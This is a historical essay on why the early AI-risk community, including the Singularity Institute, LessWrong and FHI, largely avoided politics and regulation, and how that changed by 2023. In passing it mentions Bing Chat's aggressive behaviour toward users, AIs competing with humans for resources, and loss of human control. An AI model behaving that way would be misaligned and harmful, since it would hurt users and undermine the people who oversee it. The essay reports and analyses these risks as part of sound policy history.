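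One person asked whether the politicization of AI risk wasn't something to celebrate, since the issue could not be taken seriously without becoming political. The member who had raised the question answered that mistakes about existential risk do more harm than mistakes about anything else, so people should be especially careful to reason well about it. The other side argued that politicization was an unavoidable stage and much better than no one caring at all.

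Both sides had a point, but they were using the same word differently. One meant organized political conflict, and the other meant people losing the ability to judge evidence, which such conflict does not necessarily cause. The exchange was too short to settle anything, but it shows that some people on LessWrong in 2012 saw political attention as a sign of progress.

### MIRI asks how policy-makers would cope

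In September 2013 MIRI published *How well will policy-makers handle AGI*, a more systematic comparison with past events. Jonah Sinick examined how governments had dealt with earlier dangers to judge how much special effort AI required. If officials usually handle such dangers well, a small charity can leave more of the work to them.

Sinick and MIRI compared each case with the invention of artificial general intelligence on six points. The threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time, and the world has very little experience with it. A good outcome may require difficult cooperation between countries and a lot of careful work in advance. Policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

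Climate change was a poor match, mainly because of the fifth point. The worst effects of warming will probably fall on disadvantaged people in poor countries, so the officials who decide on emissions have less to lose personally than they would from an AI that could kill them too. The expected damage also seemed far smaller. The study estimated losses of about 20% of yearly GDP for the world's poorest people in a middling scenario, and rated human extinction from warming very unlikely. MIRI concluded that efforts against climate change probably reveal little about how officials would handle AI.

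Officials' incentives on AI and climate change may be more alike than this suggests. In a LessWrong discussion of the same question, a commenter pointed out that whoever acts carefully on AI bears the burden alone, losing money and pride and risking that someone else publishes first, while the whole world shares the danger. The same is true of a country that cuts its emissions. Personal danger motivates officials only if they believe in it, and a politician who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely or decades away may behave much as politicians have on the climate.

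The financial crisis of 2008 looked like a better comparison and gave MIRI "some small reason to be concerned". People in power failed to prevent it, even though it hurt them as well as ordinary workers. Sinick relied mainly on a book by Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, and identified two failings that could recur with AI. First, senior officials were overconfident and dismissed unlikely disasters. Larry Summers and others, for example, ignored warnings about excessive borrowing from Brooksley Born, a regulator. Second, some dangers fell outside every agency's responsibilities, so each could assume that another would deal with them.

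The remaining cases gave little guidance. Geomagnetic storms, which can damage satellites and power grids, were too small a danger to compare. International cooperation eradicated smallpox, but people had known that disease for millennia. Sinick looked only briefly at the Cuban missile crisis, in which leaders made many poor decisions even though their own lives were at stake, and at the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, on which governments may have acted surprisingly fast. MIRI presented these findings as initial and said it could not yet draw confident conclusions.

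The study tested the competence of elites. None of its six points concerns political parties, voters or companies that might fund efforts to create doubt, so its verdict on climate change is not evidence about whether AI risk could divide the public in the same way. A study of partisanship would have examined whether a rich industry stood to lose, whether the remedy offended one party's principles and whether one party's leaders took up the cause first. Climate change would have been an obvious case to include, and the ozone layer a useful comparison, since governments restricted an industry's products in that case and may still have acted quickly.

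Some people expected the public to be easier to convince about AI than about climate change. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion was hopeful because people already believed dangerous AI called for caution, while climate campaigners were still struggling to show that their threat was real. On this view, the films that had embarrassed members in 2009 had been somewhat useful.

### Doubt as a business strategy

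In 2018, Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, examined how organized doubt could affect the debate about superintelligence. He distinguished people who express doubt to improve everyone's understanding from people who express it for another purpose, such as avoiding regulation, though one person can have both motives. Baum claimed only that others could make political use of the doubters' views, not that the doubters were wrong about superintelligence.

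His model was the tobacco industry. From the 1950s, cigarette companies answered evidence that smoking causes cancer by insisting to officials and the public, rather than to scientists, that the science was unsettled. They did not need to prove that smoking was safe, because a government waiting for certainty does not regulate. Other industries later used the same strategy for acid rain, toxic chemicals and global warming.

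Baum thought doubt about superintelligence could be even more effective, for four reasons. The people who know most about AI also build it, as if tobacco growers were the leading experts on cancer. Many academics had sincere doubts dating from the AI winters, so companies would not have to pay for sceptics. The uncertainty is also hard to remove, because nobody can safely test a technology whose existence might be catastrophic, whereas the core of climate science is fairly simple physics. Finally, companies such as Facebook and Google controlled much of what people read, which oil companies never did.

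In 2018 Baum was mostly warning about a future problem. He found no advertising campaigns and few personal attacks, and most of the debate looked like ordinary intellectual disagreement. The clearest hints of the problem were academics protecting their field's reputation and executives such as Mark Zuckerberg playing down the danger. But he also cited a survey of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence, only two of which dismissed the risks. He noted that a company could instead express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment.

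Baum's argument covers only one of the mechanisms behind the partisan split on climate change. Paid campaigns to spread doubt can persuade voters of both parties equally, but on climate change they appealed mostly to Republicans because they came with arguments against government and for business. It was less obvious which party would be more receptive to doubt about AI risk. Technology entrepreneurs mostly held liberal views but opposed regulation. Employees of the large AI companies gave mainly to Democrats, but the companies had begun to shift their donations towards Republicans. Anyone predicting in 2018 that AI risk would split the parties would have had to guess which side each would take.

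### When the climate comparison became a fear

The fear that AI risk would divide the public as climate change had first appears in plain terms in 2023, in *AI scares and changing public beliefs*. The LessWrong post came out after aggressive behaviour by Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat alarmed users and journalists. Its author, who had done academic research on cognitive biases, expected more such scares and wanted the community to be ready for them. The post cites Guber's study and urges advocates to "not let the same polarization happen" with AI.

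A few earlier remarks point in this direction. The member who complained around 2012 about downvoted comments on global warming asked what would happen if AI became as controversial, but he was worried about whether LessWrong could still discuss it. The written record from before 2015 is thin, and people may well have voiced the fear in conversations or emails that nobody published. A public statement from between 2015 and 2022 could also turn up. The surviving texts are better evidence of a fear of looking foolish than of a fear of partisanship, so anyone who explains the early community's silence by a fear of partisanship is, for now, relying on memory or inference.

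The 2023 post somewhat overstates the shift in public opinion on climate change. It claims that half the public became substantially more sceptical as the evidence grew. The share of Republicans who thought warming had begun did fall from 46% in 2007 to 29% in 2010, but Republicans were not half the public, and the share had recovered to 41% by 2016.

The post blames motivated reasoning and the social rewards of agreeing with one's friends, and most of its advice is about manners. It says advocates should show respect, admit uncertainty, give people time to think and avoid making them feel stupid. It also warns that an audience will take someone who announces doom with 99% certainty for a crank. This is sensible advice for a conversation, and it would also have helped with the ridicule that worried people in 2009 and 2010. But if voters mostly follow politicians, good manners among researchers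 will not prevent a party split. Research on the climate debate suggests a different precaution, having well-known figures from both parties speak about the danger before either party claims it. According to the post, there was still time for persuasion in 2023 because most people's views on AI risk were weak and did not yet follow tribal lines.

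## Dealings with activists and legislators before 2015

The early AI risk community's fears must partly be inferred, but its working documents list the people it tried to reach. The most complete of these is the strategic plan the Singularity Institute published in August 2011. Luke Muehlhauser, who began work on the plan as an intern and soon afterwards became executive director, spent more than 100 hours on it. He met every staff member and revised the text until all of them could support it.

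### The audiences in the 2011 plan

| Audience | What the staff planned |
|---|---|
| Researchers | Hire more of them, build relationships with professors, offer large prizes, host academics on sabbatical |
| Students | Visit universities and mathematics and programming contests, run a two-week summer programme for the most gifted |
| Donors | Keep a database, write to them more often, thank them publicly, find corporate sponsors for the Singularity Summit |
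| Media and general readers | Seek coverage on public radio and technology websites, help documentary crews, publish Yudkowsky's books on rationality |
| Sympathetic communities | Work with humanists, critical thinkers and "optimal philanthropy" (soon renamed effective altruism), keep LessWrong active |

The Singularity Institute's plan does not mention legislators, regulators, civil servants, trade unions, environmental groups or critics of technology. The closest thing to a political organization in it is the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that Bostrom had co-founded, and the Singularity Institute's staff planned only to place articles on its website. They may have spoken to officials, since phone calls and lunches leave few public traces, but such contacts were not part of the Singularity Institute's programme.

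The staff also said that if yearly fundraising grew by $500,000, they would hire two more researchers, run the summer programme, offer the prizes, host visiting professors and hold workshops. That increase would have roughly doubled the budget they had reported a few months earlier. They did not ask for a policy analyst, so a lack of money cannot be the whole reason for the missing political work.

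Outreach was mostly meant to recruit people. When Karnofsky interviewed the staff in February 2011, they described "evangelism" as a way to interest more people and prepare for a future team that would build friendly AI. In 2012 Muehlhauser told Reddit users that the institute was "basically a math research institute plus an advocacy group". He listed its short-term goals as launching a centre for teaching rationality, publishing two e-books, holding the next Summit and finishing several papers.

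LessWrong members discussed the plan in the thread *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011). They asked why the staff would hand over rationality training to a new organization but keep the Summit, and whether prizes would motivate mathematicians. One reader wanted the institute to answer its best critics, including Karnofsky and Hanson, and another liked the plan enough to donate a further $500. Nobody asked for a political programme, so there was no need to cite the norm against politics.

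### A hearing in Congress

Members of Congress had discussed superhuman AI eight years before that plan. On 9 April 2003 the House Committee on Science (2003) held a hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, while considering a bill to fund the research. The witnesses included Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, a small Californian nonprofit that promoted nanotechnology and had published safety guidelines for it, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who later helped the Singularity Institute start its Summit. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), he argued that people had a moral duty to keep developing technology because so much suffering remained. Langdon Winner, an academic critic of technology, proposed panels of ordinary citizens to consider such questions. The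 newsletter NetFuture published an abridged text of his testimony.

Two Democrats on the committee, Brad Sherman and Chris Bell, then tried to reserve 5% of the research money for studying social and ethical consequences, the same share as in the Human Genome Project. According to The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003), Sherman thought one of humanity's last big decisions might be whether a genetically engineered creature or a computer would replace humans as the dominant species. The committee voted the proposal down. At the spending levels Congress later authorized for 2005, 5% would have been about $40 million, or 80 times what the Singularity Institute spent annually around 2011.

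Sherman's worry still entered federal law. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, which President George W. Bush signed in December 2003, requires the national research programme to consider societal concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The Act also provides for public discussion through means such as citizens' panels, and it ordered a study of whether nanotechnology needed safety standards, with AI as one of the topics. The text does not identify who added these passages, but Sherman is the most likely source of the one about AI.

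Hibbard mentioned in May 2003 that members of SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had started for discussing the singularity, had talked about the testimony at the hearing, and that some of them saw regulation as interference with their research. Sherman returned to the subject in December 2007 with *Congressman Sherman Speech on Artificial Intelligence* (Sherman, 2007), which his office updated in 2013. He described engineered intelligence as a more explosive issue than the spread of nuclear weapons, and said he had urged the Pentagon's research agency to build useful computers that were not self-aware, or at least not ambitious. Much later he proposed a bill, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, about AI that develops objectives of its own.

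A briefing could have helped Sherman, who took comfort from the thought that an intelligent computer might have no survival instinct. He compared it to his washing machine, which didn't seem to care whether he turned it off. But an AI doesn't need a survival instinct to be dangerous. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued that AIs with many different goals would have a use for the same scarce resources that people need to live. Explaining this to a congressman who already took the subject seriously would have required a flight and an afternoon. Someone from the institute may have tried, but the 2011 plan contains nothing similar.

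### Yudkowsky's case against regulation and activists

Yudkowsky had worked out his objections to regulation two years before the hearing. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he gave minus signs to regulation and to "relinquishment", an agreement never to develop the technology. He gave a plus sign to "selective support", which means choosing a technology and speeding it up. It appealed because supporters could achieve something without first reaching some threshold of political power.

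Yudkowsky expected a committee to enforce whatever rules sounded most plausible to its members, and thought these would be unbreakable commands like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories. His better argument was that no court could check whether a project's designers had really understood friendliness. A law can order programmers to divide their code into modules, but a programmer who doesn't understand the idea will write code that only looks modular, and Yudkowsky thought the same would happen with friendliness. A review board would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and it could do harm by imposing its ideas on the rest.

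This is a serious objection to a law that prescribes how to design an AI. It is much weaker against a duty to report accidents or a limit on computing power, since inspectors can check compliance with these without a theory of friendly AI. Yudkowsky mainly considered laws about design, probably because people kept proposing them to him.

He was even more doubtful about activists. He argued that if a movement against AI won a ban, it would stop safety ideas from spreading among academics and hand the lead to countries or factions that cared less about safety. Even if it failed, it would spread the idea that AI is evil, and the public would reject friendly AI too. He conceded that activists could avoid much of this harm by describing AI accurately and criticizing careless projects a little more than careful ones, but he thought that hoping for a group with so much scientific knowledge and emotional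 maturity "verges on fantasy". He also called some existing campaigners' tactics unethical. In *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, a mailing list post from the same period, Yudkowsky refused to accept that slowing down would reduce the risk until somebody argued for it in as much detail as he had argued the opposite.

Hibbard's criticism in May 2003 forced Yudkowsky to be more specific. In his reply, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) added government competence to the things that history teaches people not to trust, but he wrote far more about how AI would work. He thought Hibbard's political proposals assumed that AI would improve gradually in many places at once, that making it moral was easy, and that government workers could look at a design and tell whether it was safe. He rejected all three assumptions. He wrote that if the AI in question could not improve itself rapidly,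 he might treat it as "ordinary politics".

Later that month Yudkowsky issued a challenge to name one specific, enforceable rule that would make a safe singularity more likely. He said every supporter of AI regulation had so far failed to meet it. Hibbard answered within three days. His rule covered any machine that learns and can perform at least roughly 10^15 operations per second. The machine's only initial goal would have to be human happiness, which it would recognize from faces, voices and body language.

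To enforce this, Hibbard suggested letting only a government project build such machines, or licensing other projects and placing inspectors in their design teams. Since few factories can make advanced chips, he wanted to restrict the most powerful chips to inspected computing centres. He also proposed an international inspection body like the one for nuclear energy. He admitted that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement and that professionals would have to improve the plan.

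The plan's weakest part was the goal it required. Yudkowsky objected in his later chapter on strategy that an AI rewarded for smiling faces might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of them. The numbers would also have become outdated, since one version of the plan restricted the sale of chips above 10^12 operations per second, and graphics cards for home computers reached that speed in about 2008. But a legislator could have started from the limit on computing power, control of the chip supply and resident inspectors, which don't depend on the faulty goal. The two men disagreed about whether politics would work, but neither treated it as an unfit subject in this exchange, which took place nearly four years before "Politics is the Mind-Killer".

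### Policy papers and a panel of scientists

The Singularity Institute produced some research on policy. Carl Shulman presented a paper, "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions," at a European conference on computing and philosophy in July 2009. In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged that society as a whole has to deal with major technological risks. They recommended research on international cooperation and on avoiding an arms race that the least careful competitor might win. They also thought the benefits of AI would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce, so they concentrated on friendly AI. Both papers were written for scholars and did not ask governments to act, though they could have helped an official who came across them.

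In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's leading professional body, convened a panel of prominent researchers on the long-term future of AI. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had debated the safety of genetic engineering in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel was sceptical overall that there would be an intelligence explosion or that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale. One of the panel's three subgroups suggested telling people and organizations that such radical outcomes were unlikely, and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

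A legislator who called a leading AI researcher to check the institute's claims would probably have heard similar advice. But the panel's members also agreed that more research into verifying how complex systems behave would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that technical work could establish how likely one was. They also discussed legal liability and criminal uses of AI. Anyone who wanted a modest research programme on AI safety could have quoted the panel, even though most of its members rejected the main reason for wanting one.

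### Money, timelines and reputation

The tax filings confirm that the institute was poor. According to the data site Civic Intelligence, its net assets were $439,831 in 2010 and $430,443 in 2011, each less than a year's spending. It had also reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009, according to the examination of its finances in *SIAI*. The institute could not have afforded a lobbying office in Washington, but the staff could have paid for a little political work by giving up something else. One employee on the $60,000 that the institute's president earned would have taken about 12% of the $500,000 budget, and the 2007 Summit alone had cost $101,577.

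The institute depended on a few donors, and at least one important donor, Tallinn, would not have welcomed the exchange. In a May 2011 phone call with Karnofsky about the institute, Tallinn said that tools for building safer AI were clearly more valuable than awareness of the problem (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). He also thought the institute had enough money for what it was already doing.

Long timelines gave another reason to put off political work. As of 2012, Muehlhauser's most likely date for superhuman AI was around 2060. Few politicians would spend effort on a danger 48 years away, and the 2010 paper recommended work whose benefits would grow over time. But a good relationship with an interested congressman also grows more useful over time, and Yudkowsky had written that movements take decades to build, so a distant date was a reason to start small rather than never start. Sherman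 had understood the witnesses in 2003 to expect computers to surpass human intelligence in about 25 years, so he was working with a shorter timeline than the institute's director.

The wish for scientific credibility explains more, and it appears in the plan. The institute wanted to publish more research partly to improve its reputation and so help it raise money and work with talented people. After Muehlhauser's appointment, a LessWrong member asked how he would respond to doubts about the institute's rigour, and claimed that essentially no academics believed it did high-quality research. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, took part in the call with Tallinn and found the idea of friendly and unfriendly AI so vague that it might not apply to whatever actually happened. If sympathetic listeners reacted this way, it made sense to convince scientists before approaching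 a committee that would ask those scientists for advice.

Putting scientists first does not explain why the staff planned no political work for afterwards. If they had only wanted to postpone it, they could have named a condition for starting, such as a supportive statement from AI researchers, but the plan has none. They saw research as the way to solve the problem and valued a better reputation because it would lead to more research.

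### Distrust of government and libertarian views

Yudkowsky wrote about his distrust of government in 2001 and again in 2003, so it is one of the best-documented explanations. It is hard to separate from his local strategy, because both led him to conclude that a capable private team should do the work. He conceded to Hibbard that slower kinds of AI could be left to ordinary politics, which he would have had no reason to do if he had simply thought governments incompetent. This suggests that his expectation of a sudden takeoff mattered more. He gave this reason consistently for years, which makes it less likely that he was only offering the more respectable of his reasons.

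Libertarian views probably made the distrust more comfortable. About a third of respondents to LessWrong's 2011 survey called themselves libertarians, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that having a bright idea is no good reason to demand power over other people. In a 2016 Scientific American interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he wanted hiring to be as easy as it was in 1900 and favoured replacing income taxes with taxes on consumption and land. But he also accepted some safety nets and wanted to copy Singapore's healthcare system. Someone with these views could easily have supported a government grant for safety research or a small reporting rule. Libertarian leanings therefore explain a lack of enthusiasm for heavy regulation much better than a lack of contact with officials.

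### Groups outside the forum

The Foresight Institute is the most useful comparison, because it was also a small California nonprofit that expected technology to transform the world. Its president testified before Congress in 2003, four years before Yudkowsky's essay on politics, so small size and futurist ideas did not prevent an organization from testifying. But Foresight had a big advantage, because Congress was already preparing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on nanotechnology and needed witnesses. Nobody was preparing a comparable bill on AI safety, so the Singularity Institute would have had to create its own opportunity or use the limited one that Sherman offered.

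FHI's clearest documented briefing from this period is the 2014 paper for the British government's chief scientific adviser, written nine years after FHI opened. There may have been earlier meetings that left no report. FHI had Oxford's name, a funder's encouragement and no rule against politics, yet it took most of a decade to produce a prominent briefing, so it must have been hard to interest policymakers in the subject itself.

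Two other groups started too late to show much about whether rationalist culture discouraged dealings with governments. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011. Tallinn, the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. Rees already sat in the House of Lords, so the Cambridge centre began with access to Parliament that the Singularity Institute never had. It is unclear whether either group approached governments in its first years. If they did, that would be some evidence that rationalist culture held the Singularity Institute back, but the founders' professional standing and the growing interest in AI after 2012 could also explain the difference. Tallinn also funded the Singularity Institute's research, which did not stop him from helping to found a centre with a member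 of the House of Lords.

### How much the norm explains

Timing is the best evidence that the norm was incidental. Yudkowsky rejected regulation and activism in 2001, defended that position in 2003 and set out the local strategy in 2006, all before the essay on politics. His reasons concerned verification, sudden takeoff, bad committees and rival countries. Neither the 2011 strategic plan nor the 2010 paper cites the harm that politics does to reasoning. Someone who knew nothing about the norm could have predicted most of the plan from these earlier arguments, the budget and the donors' preferences.

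Comparing the years before and after 2007 cannot show whether the norm affected the institute's political activity, however. The institute had no visible political programme before or after the essay, and a norm can't reduce activity that is already close to zero. Its effect would have appeared later, as a failure to begin when circumstances improved. They had improved by 2011, when the institute had more money and tens of thousands of readers, and a congressman was giving speeches about superhuman machines.

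The case that the norm mattered therefore rests on recruitment. The plan called the rationality community a crucial source of money and talent, and the institute cultivated that community on LessWrong. Members could lose points for raising a political subject, and when Crowley tried in 2009 to discuss political ways of saving the world, the replies mostly gave reasons to do something else. A forum like that will supply mathematicians and programmers more readily than people who know how a committee works. It also gave the institute's leaders few chances to hear a good argument against a strategy that dated from 2001. The replies to the plan did not discuss politics, as one would expect if this explanation were right, but also if readers simply agreed with the strategy.

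In 2001, Yudkowsky warned against "injecting politics" into research on friendly AI because he feared that political influence would replace a fair contest of ideas. He made nearly the same complaint about political argument in his 2007 essay. The norm against politics and the institute's neglect of legislators may both come from this attitude. If so, the essay gave a memorable name to an attitude that was already guiding the institute's choices.

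People who blame the essay directly are mostly relying on memory. In online discussions after 2022, some members of the effective altruism movement listed it, along with libertarianism and the expectation of a sudden takeoff, as a reason the field had neglected governments. One acknowledged relying on social experience and intuition. Such memories deserve some weight, because a norm can discourage people without being written down, and those who felt discouraged are the best witnesses. But these people already knew that AI had become a political issue, which makes the earlier neglect look stranger than it did at the time.

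On this evidence, the norm was probably a minor cause. Without it, the Singularity Institute would still have put research first in 2011, because its founder, donors and staff all had other reasons to. If the forum had been more open to political questions, the institute might have found one or two people who wanted to call Sherman's office, and might have debated earlier whether its strategy still made sense. That debate began after 2014. When Nate Soares became MIRI's executive director in 2015, he wrote under the name So8res that he would be thinking much more about global coordination than he had as a researcher.

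## From private persuasion to public campaigning, 2015 to 2026

### A closed conference and a cautious funder

A few months before Soares took over at MIRI, people worried about AI risk had their biggest success so far by talking to scientists in private. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then a new volunteer-run group led by Max Tegmark, brought them together with leading AI researchers at a conference in Puerto Rico. The organizers kept journalists out so that everyone could speak freely. An open letter followed, calling for more research on keeping AI systems "robust and beneficial". GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) lists the founders of DeepMind and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman also signed, six years after their panel of AI researchers expressed scepticism about an intelligence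 explosion.

Elon Musk then gave $10 million for research grants, about 20 times the Singularity Institute's annual spending around 2011. More than 300 applicants asked for a total of nearly $100 million. The letter recommended research without restricting anyone, so no one had a reason to organize against it. It was also vague enough that GiveWell could not tell whether the signatories meant to endorse the worry about losing control of AI.

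This assessment came from the Open Philanthropy Project, then part of GiveWell and later the field's largest funder. Its staff thought that advocating regulation "would be premature" because people did not yet understand the risks or the policy options well. They also considered whether funding research might provoke unwarranted laws. They guessed that it would make such laws less likely, both because the risks would be studied carefully and because officials would see less need to step in if computer scientists were visibly dealing with the danger.

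Karnofsky explained the caution at more length in May 2016, when he announced that AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy. He thought regulation then would probably slow useful systems that posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. He also thought that people paid to study the misuse of AI would have an incentive to attract as much attention to it as possible. Exaggerated press coverage could then lead to hasty rules, and AI researchers who opposed the rules might become hostile to the whole subject. He was willing to fund independent analysis of regulation, even if the analysts argued against it for the foreseeable future. Neither he nor the 2015 assessment gave a split between Democrats and Republicans as a reason for caution.

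Karnofsky was probably right that a law written in 2016 would have suited the AI of 2023 poorly. But he also saw at least a 10% chance of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within 20 years, and he argued that philanthropists should support new fields long before anyone needs them. He applied this argument to technical research and policy analysis. It applied equally well to training a few people to work with legislators, which would not have committed anyone to a particular bill.

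### A blind spot and a run for Congress

In *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* (2021), Andrew Critch, a former MIRI researcher, wrote that the rationalist community overlooked power dynamics, or at least saw them unclearly. He had been urging people to study what happens when many AI systems serve many people and organizations with different interests. He reported that LessWrong readers were much harder to interest in this than conscientious AI researchers with no ties to the rationalists.

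This is one man's experience, and it has two plausible explanations. A forum that discourages politics may attract people who would rather not think about conflicting interests. But anyone who accepted Yudkowsky's first-mover argument also had a reason to ignore bargaining among many AIs, which would hardly matter if a single AI decided the outcome for everyone.

The following year Carrick Flynn, a member of the wider community who had worked on AI policy as a research affiliate of FHI, entered the Democratic primary for a new congressional district in Oregon. His supporters hoped mainly that he would advance pandemic prevention, with AI a secondary concern. Protect Our Future, a political action committee, spent $11.3 million on the race, according to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried learns crypto donations don’t always win elections*. This was several times the previous record for a single group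 in a House primary. Nearly all the committee's money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who, like Flynn, called himself an effective altruist. Flynn's own campaign raised and spent another $1,147,786, according to ProPublica's *Carrick Flynn For Oregon*.

Flynn lost to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, by 36.7% to 18.6% in an early count reported in the Wallowa County Chieftain's *Other view* (2022). He finished with 13,052 votes, so he and his backers spent about $950 per vote. Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022) reported that he conceded on election night and offered to knock on doors for Salinas.

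People drew different lessons from the defeat. In *Some potential lessons from Carrick's congressional bid*, Daniel Eth argued that what effective altruists had learned might be worth more than the campaign had cost, and that they should generally be more ambitious. The Chieftain wrote that candidates who appealed to their party's base had done well that day. Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire's Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) put some of the blame on the advertising. Salinas was running a television advertisement about abortion rights just as the Supreme Court's draft decision against them leaked. Flynn's backers responded with a confusing advertisement about his mother and then attacked Salinas.

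One observer blamed Flynn's loss on bad luck. The campaign arm of the Hispanic members of Congress saw Salinas as its only real chance to add a Hispanic Democrat that year and was ready to spend heavily on her, so Flynn might have beaten a different opponent with the same money. But two other candidates with cryptocurrency fortunes funded their own campaigns and came third and sixth. Newspaper coverage of Flynn had also come to focus mainly on how much was spent to support him.

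Bankman-Fried's company collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud, which hurt the reputation of everyone he had funded. The race is weak evidence of whether AI risk would divide the parties, because only Democrats were competing and AI was hardly an issue.

### Grace asks why nobody tried to slow AI down

On 22 December 2022, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Katja Grace of AI Impacts published "Let's think about slowing down AI". She had spent months asking people who feared extinction why they did not try to slow AI progress. She thanked Tallinn, Vassar and Muehlhauser, among many others, for discussion or encouragement. She complained that people applied a double standard, because they had spent a decade and a half on the extraordinarily ambitious task of designing a perfectly good superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing down as unrealistic because it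 required coordinating many people. She wrote that if Yudkowsky had been as easily discouraged by technical obstacles in 2005, there would be no AI safety community.

These are the main reasons she had heard, with her answers:

| Reason for not trying | Grace's answer |
|---|---|
| Less careful companies or countries would get ahead | Nobody has a reason to race if the likely prize is extinction |
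| The whole world would have to coordinate | Custom, stigma and similar local laws often do this without a treaty, as with human cloning |
| It would betray friends at AI companies | Many of them fear extinction too, and they have no right to endanger everyone |
| The public will never follow the argument | Taxi drivers and other strangers usually found it plausible |
| Regulators don't understand AI | Clumsy rules also slow things down |
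| A delay would last only a few years | Research, diplomacy and public opinion can all change a lot in a few years |

Grace also suspected that people had motives they were less ready to defend. Some, she thought, hoped that advanced AI would arrive in time to save them from ageing. Others disliked conflict or looking like Luddites, and some associated "slow down AI" with sabotage or terrorism. She agreed with another writer that slowing down AI had been a nearly taboo subject.

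Her list of about 18 reasons and motives includes neither a partisan split nor the harm that politics does to reasoning. She warned that she knew only one part of a large community, and people may not have mentioned an attitude they took for granted. Still, if fear of partisanship had been a major reason for inaction in 2022, it should have come up in months of such conversations.

Grace listed valuable technologies that societies had held back out of caution, to show that such restraint is ordinary. American regulators, for instance, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The example also shows that restraint can be a mistake, but Grace used it only as evidence that restraint happens.

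Her answer about racing uses a simple game. Two rivals each decide whether to build powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit, and a sole builder takes 10 units from the other. If anyone builds, there is also a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which both lose 10 units and nobody gains anything. These are one player's average results:

| | The rival builds | The rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −6 | −1 |
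| **Refrain** | −10 | 0 |

With these costs, each player should build regardless of what the other does if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, and refrain regardless if it is above 90%. Between those figures, each player's best choice is to do whatever the other does, and both are better off refraining if each trusts the other to do so.

Grace stressed that she had made the numbers up, and the most doubtful assumption is that extinction is no worse than losing to a rival. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 units, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%, so mutual restraint makes sense over a much wider range. The upper threshold stays at 90%, because in this game a second builder adds no danger. So a government convinced that its rival will build still has a reason to build too, however terrible extinction would be. Restraint then depends on changing what each side expects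 of the other, through diplomacy and inspections.

In a more detailed model that AI Impacts published with the essay, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing extinction and the rival spends everything on speed. A side that works only on safety cannot finish first, but half of the benefit of its safety work reaches the rival. Working only on safety is still the best policy, because a rival winning with half-safe AI is less dangerous than either side winning with unsafe AI. With other plausible numbers, the conclusion reverses, and Grace claimed only that the case for racing is much less obvious than people assume.

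Her answer about regulators is the weakest. Clumsy rules do slow things down, but they also slow safety research and harmless products, and they give every affected company a reason to fight them. The experiments on solution aversion suggest another drawback, since people who dislike a remedy become less willing to believe in the problem.

One reviewer on LessWrong ranked the essay among the most important posts of 2022 and thought that many people, including the reviewer, had changed strategy around the time it appeared. But the reviewer worried about the arguments against AI that then caught on with the public. These concerned jobs, copyright, disinformation and romance, and most of them would apply to many technologies that nobody should stop. The reviewer wrote that an alliance with people who make these arguments might be worthwhile, but that it is hard to be in one without confusing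 your beliefs with those of your allies.

A LessWrong member had raised the same worry about coalitions in 2012, and it now concerned coalitions that actually existed. The reviewer candidly reported feeling the pressure personally, but that is weak evidence.

### The pause letter and the AI ethics researchers

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 asked for a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it. Yudkowsky did not, because he thought it asked for too little, and he called for an indefinite worldwide halt in a *Time* article. None of the leading companies paused, but the letter got the subject into newspapers around the world. Unlike the 2015 letter, it asked particular companies to stop doing something.

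Some of the angriest criticism came from researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as biased software, the mistreatment of workers and the concentration of power. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) collects remarks that they and people worried about uncontrollable AI made about each other.

The ethics researchers felt the other camp looked down on their work. Companies had fired some ethics researchers for raising problems and then invested heavily in research on uncontrollable AI. The ethics researchers accused the other camp of hijacking the conversation and drawing money and officials' attention to a speculative danger. They also thought its science was sloppy, with false analogies to nuclear weapons and no clear account of how AI would kill everyone. Some said wealthy people worry about extinction because it is the only harm from AI that would reach them.

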